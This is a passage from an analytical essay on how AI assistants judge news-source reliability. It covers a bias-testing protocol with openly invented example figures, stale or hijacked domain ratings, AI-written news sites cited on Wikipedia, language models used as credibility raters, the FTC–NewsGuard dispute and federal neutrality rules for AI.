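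The choice of outlets also matters. *Brand-as-Memory* used eight famous outlets with very different reputations, whereas a third of the sites in the numerical test were obscure, and models may have known almost nothing about them. Finally, models in the numerical test had a reason to ignore every source when they already knew the answer, while a model choosing between similar articles has little besides the names on which to base its choice.

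These explanations are plausible, but the studies used different models, outlets and questions, so we can't tell from them how much each explanation contributes. Testing the same models, outlets and claims in both formats would answer that. Whatever the result, developers need both kinds of test, because an assistant first chooses which pages to use and then decides how much to believe them.

### A test protocol

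A developer could combine the best parts of these tests as follows:

1. **Match real outlets.** Use an audit to find pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same accuracy on the same subject. Include accurate, middling and inaccurate pairs, and make the two outlets in each pair about equally well known. Check several hundred claims from each outlet, or some of the matches will be luck.
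2. **Add unknown outlets.** Invent some with a record of 18 correct claims out of 20, some with 10 out of 20 and some with no record. Give a few of those without a record impressive names, to see whether a name alone earns trust.
3. **Choose uncertain claims.** Use checked claims, some true and some false, to which the model gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 when it sees no source. Recent local news is a good place to find them.
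4. **Measure belief.** Attribute each claim to every outlet in turn, starting a new conversation each time, and ask how likely the claim is to be true.
5. **Measure choice.** Show the model two equally accurate articles on the same event and ask it to pick one. Do this with the names shown, hidden and swapped, and with the articles in both orders.
6. **Measure what it repeats.** Give the model an unreliable page as its only source. Record separately whether it states the claim as fact, reports it with a warning or declines to answer.
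7. **Test the real system.** Use the same instructions, labels and web addresses that users' questions will involve, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The belief test can show how reliable the model takes each outlet to be. If its probability for a claim goes from *p* to *q*, divide the new odds, *q* / (1 − *q*), by the old odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). If the result is *k*, the implied reliability is *k* / (1 + *k*). Some invented results show how to read it:

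| Outlet | Accuracy on checked claims | Probability before | Probability after | Implied reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlet | 90% | 0.30 | 0.79 | 90% |
| Right-leaning outlet | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Unknown outlet, right 18 times out of 20 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 86% |
| Unknown outlet with no record | Not known | 0.30 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Unknown outlet with no record and an impressive name | Not known | 0.30 | 0.63 | 80% |

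This model trusts the left-leaning outlet by the right amount but underrates an equally accurate right-leaning one by 20 points. Its rating of the unknown outlet with a good record is reasonable, since 20 claims leave some doubt about the outlet's true accuracy. But it rates an outlet with no record 20 points higher if the outlet has an impressive name.

One pair of outlets can't establish a partisan bias, because the model's preference for one of them may have another cause. If the differences within pairs typically vary by about 10 points for reasons unrelated to politics, 25 pairs would probably be enough to detect an average bias of 6 points, and 100 pairs to detect one of 3 points.

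## Keeping ratings current, open to appeal and independent

A reliability label describes what an outlet did in the past, and outlets change. A new owner may fire the fact-checkers, or a careless site may hire some. Domain names also change hands. Suppose Millbrook's newspaper closes and lets its web address lapse. A stranger then registers the address and fills the site with AI-written articles. The site keeps the newspaper's rating, and old links now lead to the new articles. If the newspaper was right 90% of the time and its replacement is right 60% of the time, a system using the old label will trust the new articles far too much.

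Such a mistake can last a long time. Suppose a rater reviews each outlet once a year, and a developer copies the ratings every six months. If an outlet gets a new owner just after a review, the old label could stay in the developer's search system for up to 18 months. If the developer also trains a new model once a year and training takes three months, users could still be talking to a model that learned the old label up to 33 months after the change of owner.

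Frequent small checks can catch large drops in accuracy. Suppose a developer checks 20 recent claims from an outlet rated at 90% and orders a full review if 14 or fewer are true. This would catch about 87% of outlets that had fallen to 60%, and only about 1% of unchanged outlets would get a needless review. Checking 10,000 outlets this way means checking 200,000 claims each time, so it takes less work to start with outlets that show warning signs, such as a new owner, a newly registered domain or a sudden jump in the number of articles. The developer can mark those outlets as unrated until someone has checked them, and keep the old rating for articles published before the change.

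### AI-written news sites in Wikipedia

New sites are a bigger problem because AI makes them cheap to produce. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. By comparison, NewsGuard has rated 12,765 websites across all languages, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

Wikipedia already cites some of these AI-written sites. *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), from the French research bulletin LaLIST, summarises Next's article of 12 November and reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of the sites. Next and Wikimedia France, which supports Wikipedia in France, are working together to remove the references and block new ones. In December, volunteers are cleaning up references to 31 sites, one a day. At that rate, all 2,187 would take about six years, although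 the most heavily cited sites may account for many of the references.

The count doesn't show how many of the references support false statements, because Next was looking for sites that generate their articles with AI, and such an article can repeat a true report. But a reader who sees a footnote will probably assume that a person checked the source. The references could also mislead anyone who treats a Wikipedia citation as a sign of reliability, including a model that learns from Wikipedia which sites people cite.

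### Language models as raters

Human raters can't keep up with this many sites, so researchers have tried using language models. The simplest method is to give a model a domain name and ask how credible the site is. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an audit by Yang and Menczer that did this with nine models. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. Larger models often declined to rate little-known sites, and smaller ones made more mistakes.

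Averaging the models' ratings would improve them only slightly, because the models learned from similar text and agree closely with each other. If each of the nine models has a correlation of 0.50 with the experts and 0.79 with every other model, their average will have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the experts. If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.87.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also report that models tend to give left-leaning sites higher credibility ratings, which they attribute to a leftward lean in the training text. This is a good reason to audit a model's ratings before using them, although a higher average alone doesn't prove partisan bias.

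A second method has the model apply a professional rater's criteria. In a study by Mujahid and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered 18 questions based on Media Bias/Fact Check's criteria about each outlet, and a simpler program turned the answers into a rating. When Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted this method to their own data, it matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating for 85% of outlets. Developers most need the method for new sites, but 30 new sites accounted for most of its mistakes, probably because the model was relying on what it had already learned about each outlet.

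The third method ignores the outlet's name and checks its articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, 100 at each of Media Bias/Fact Check's three credibility levels. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, compares each article with Google search results and labels it factual, mixed or misleading.
2. The same model looks for propaganda, political bias and headlines that don't match the article.
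3. The system gives recent articles more weight. Those from the outlet's latest year count fully, those from the year before count half, those from two years before count a third, and so on.
4. A decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no tests, turns the weighted totals into a rating for the outlet.

Using only the factual labels, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating 90% of the time without the date weights and 95% of the time with them. The improvement amounts to only five outlets, as the researchers count nine mistakes without the weights and four with them. The article checks agreed well with human judgement, with a correlation of 0.89 between the factual labels and the majority view of three people.

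A rating can also match Media Bias/Fact Check's without being accurate. The decision tree learns from that site's ratings, so it will tend to reproduce any bias in them. The article checks depend on Google results, which may include nothing about a local story or may repeat the same rumour about a national one.

The date weights make sense, but the rating still changes slowly. Suppose a rater checks 100 articles a year from an outlet that was right 90% of the time from 2022 to 2025 and 60% of the time in 2026. A plain average would give the outlet 84%, and the weighted average would give it 77%. If the outlet is known to have changed owners at the start of 2026, starting a new record is better.

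### When one model's ratings train the next

Developers may be tempted to use these ratings to filter or label the training text for their next model, then have that model produce the next set of ratings. Each model would then inherit some of the previous one's mistakes.

Suppose the training text makes each new model rate outlets on one political side 2 points too low, and each model also inherits 80% of the previous model's bias. The first model is off by 2 points, the second by 3.6 and the third by 4.9. The bias keeps growing towards 10 points, five times what the text alone would cause. If the developer uses enough human-checked claims to cut the inherited share to 40%, the bias levels off at about 3.3 points. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

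The developer might not notice the drift, because each new model would mostly agree with the last one, and that agreement looks like confirmation. To detect it, people need to check a random sample of claims that no model has rated, and the developer has to keep the results out of training.

### The NewsGuard case

Human raters have a different weakness, since governments can pressure them. Congress has demanded information about Wikipedia's editors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, has been in a dispute with NewsGuard since 2025.

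On 20 May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including those on its rating methods, customers and communications with those customers. The order was a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. In June the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the new company would not direct advertising according to publishers' political views unless a client asked it to.

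The FTC reworded this condition in September, after Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard rating, and others complained. According to Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, the new wording counted "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" as political views and also covered adherence to journalistic standards. This effectively stopped the company from using NewsGuard's ratings on its own initiative.

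NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand. It sued on 6 February. The FTC refused in March to cancel the demand. On 15 April the agency announced settlements with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms similar to Omnicom's. It withdrew its demand to NewsGuard the same week, saying the settlements had resolved the matter.

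NewsGuard continued its lawsuit because the merger condition was still in force. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to suspend the condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The company can ask again, but it appealed immediately. An appeals court in Washington heard the case on 6 October 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The FTC has announced that Havas, the last of the six biggest advertising companies, accepted a similar order.

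Ferguson defends the FTC's actions on competition grounds. He writes that the agency was investigating whether advertising companies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising away from certain publishers. He argues that its demand to NewsGuard can't have been a punishment for the company's ratings, because 17 organisations received demands and the others hadn't published what NewsGuard had. He adds that the merger condition applies to all raters and doesn't name any.

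NewsGuard argues that the investigation was a pretext and that Ferguson acted because he considers its ratings biased against conservatives. Before he became chairman, he had accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". NewsGuard also says its ratings are journalism, which the First Amendment protects from government punishment. After the settlements, co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz told The Washington Times (2026) that the company had no contracts with the three agencies involved, which he said undercut the FTC's claim to be worried about competition.

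The FTC is right that competitors can break the law by agreeing to boycott a publisher, however good their reasons. But its orders go further than banning such agreements. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars Dentsu from relying on ratings of publishers' journalistic standards to direct clients' advertising, even if it has made no agreement with its rivals. Clients can still ask Dentsu to use a list of outlets to include or avoid, but Dentsu can't offer one client's list to another. The FTC could reply that a narrower order would be easy to evade.

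A court has already accepted an argument like NewsGuard's in a related case. Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog, received one of the 17 demands. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that a judge blocked the demand and warned about government retaliation. The FTC appealed.

The NewsGuard case won't determine whether the ratings are biased, because neither NewsGuard's argument that the FTC acted unconstitutionally nor the FTC's argument about boycotts depends on the answer. Finding out still requires an audit.

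The orders cover advertising, so AI developers can still buy NewsGuard's ratings. But fewer advertising customers and higher legal costs may leave a rater with less money to review outlets. NewsGuard told the FTC that the demand had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the services under investigation. A developer that relies on a single rater could end up with outdated labels because of a dispute it has no part in.

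### Neutrality rules for AI the government buys

The American government has also set rules for the language models it buys. The White House budget office (OMB) issued the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* on 11 December 2025, after an executive order by President Trump against "woke" AI.

The memo requires models to be truthful and neutral. Truthful models should prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (quoted in GovExec, 2025). On neutrality, GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* says developers should not intentionally build political judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers must document how they trained the model and how it scored on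 tests of accuracy and bias.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget office decides otherwise. Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the memo bans no particular model and exempts some systems, including the Defense Department's national security systems and models with free, open-source licences.

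The two principles can conflict when a developer weighs sources. If outlets on one side are less accurate, a model that puts accuracy first will give them less weight on average, and a critic could call that a political judgement. A developer can answer this criticism well by showing that equally accurate outlets get equal weights. Publishing the weights should also help, since the memo sets a looser standard for judgements that users can see, and a secret table that marked down one side's outlets would be much harder to defend.

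### Who should decide

A developer could keep its own private list of source ratings. The best arguments for this are that the developer can mark down a hijacked domain within minutes, and that propagandists can't adjust their sites to score just above a cutoff they can't see. But nobody outside the company can test the list for partisan bias, and an outlet may never learn that it has been rated. A developer that pays some publishers for their articles also has a reason to rate them generously.

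Publishing the labels and allowing appeals lets the people who know an outlet best point out mistakes in its label. It can also lead outlets to improve. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with it. Some of those changes may be superficial, since adding writers' names is easier than checking facts. Also, an outlet with lawyers can appeal more effectively than a village newspaper.

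Appeals can also bias ratings, because outlets rarely complain that their ratings are too high. Suppose each political side has 50 outlets rated 10 points too low and 50 rated 10 points too high, so the average for each side is correct. If all the underrated outlets on one side appeal and win, while none on the other side appeal, the first side's average will be 5 points too high, even though every correction was right. A rater can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of outlets that didn't appeal, including highly rated ones.

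A fair appeal might work like this:

1. The rater shows the outlet which of its claims failed and the evidence against each one.
2. The outlet disputes particular verdicts or says that its standards have improved.
3. New checkers, who don't know the outlet's name, review the disputed verdicts. If the outlet says it has improved, they check a random sample of its recent claims.
4. The rater publishes the decision and the reasons by a fixed deadline, and developers update their tables.

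Using several competing sets of ratings makes the system less dependent on any one rater. If a government, an owner or a large customer pressures one of them, its ratings will diverge from the rest, and people can ask why. But raters that rely on the same fact-checkers, or on similar language models, may all make the same mistake. The developer still has to choose which raters to include and what to do when they disagree, and could pick the ones that suit it.

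The last option is to let users choose. People who distrust NewsGuard, Wikipedia and the developer would no longer have to accept their judgement. Both sets of federal rules partly favour this approach, since advertisers can still choose their own lists and the memo on AI makes an exception for political judgements that users request. But an outlet's actual reliability doesn't depend on a user's settings, so if one user sets it at 90% and another at 60%, at least one of them will be misinformed. Most people will probably keep the developer's default settings, so those will still matter most.

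A developer can combine these approaches by publishing its labels with the evidence behind them, drawing on several raters and hearing appeals. Users could choose whose ratings appear beside citations and whether to see low-rated sites, while the model would use the same reliability estimates for everyone when judging facts. The developer would then need secret entries only in emergencies, such as a hijacked domain, and each could expire after 30 days unless the developer published it with its reasons.
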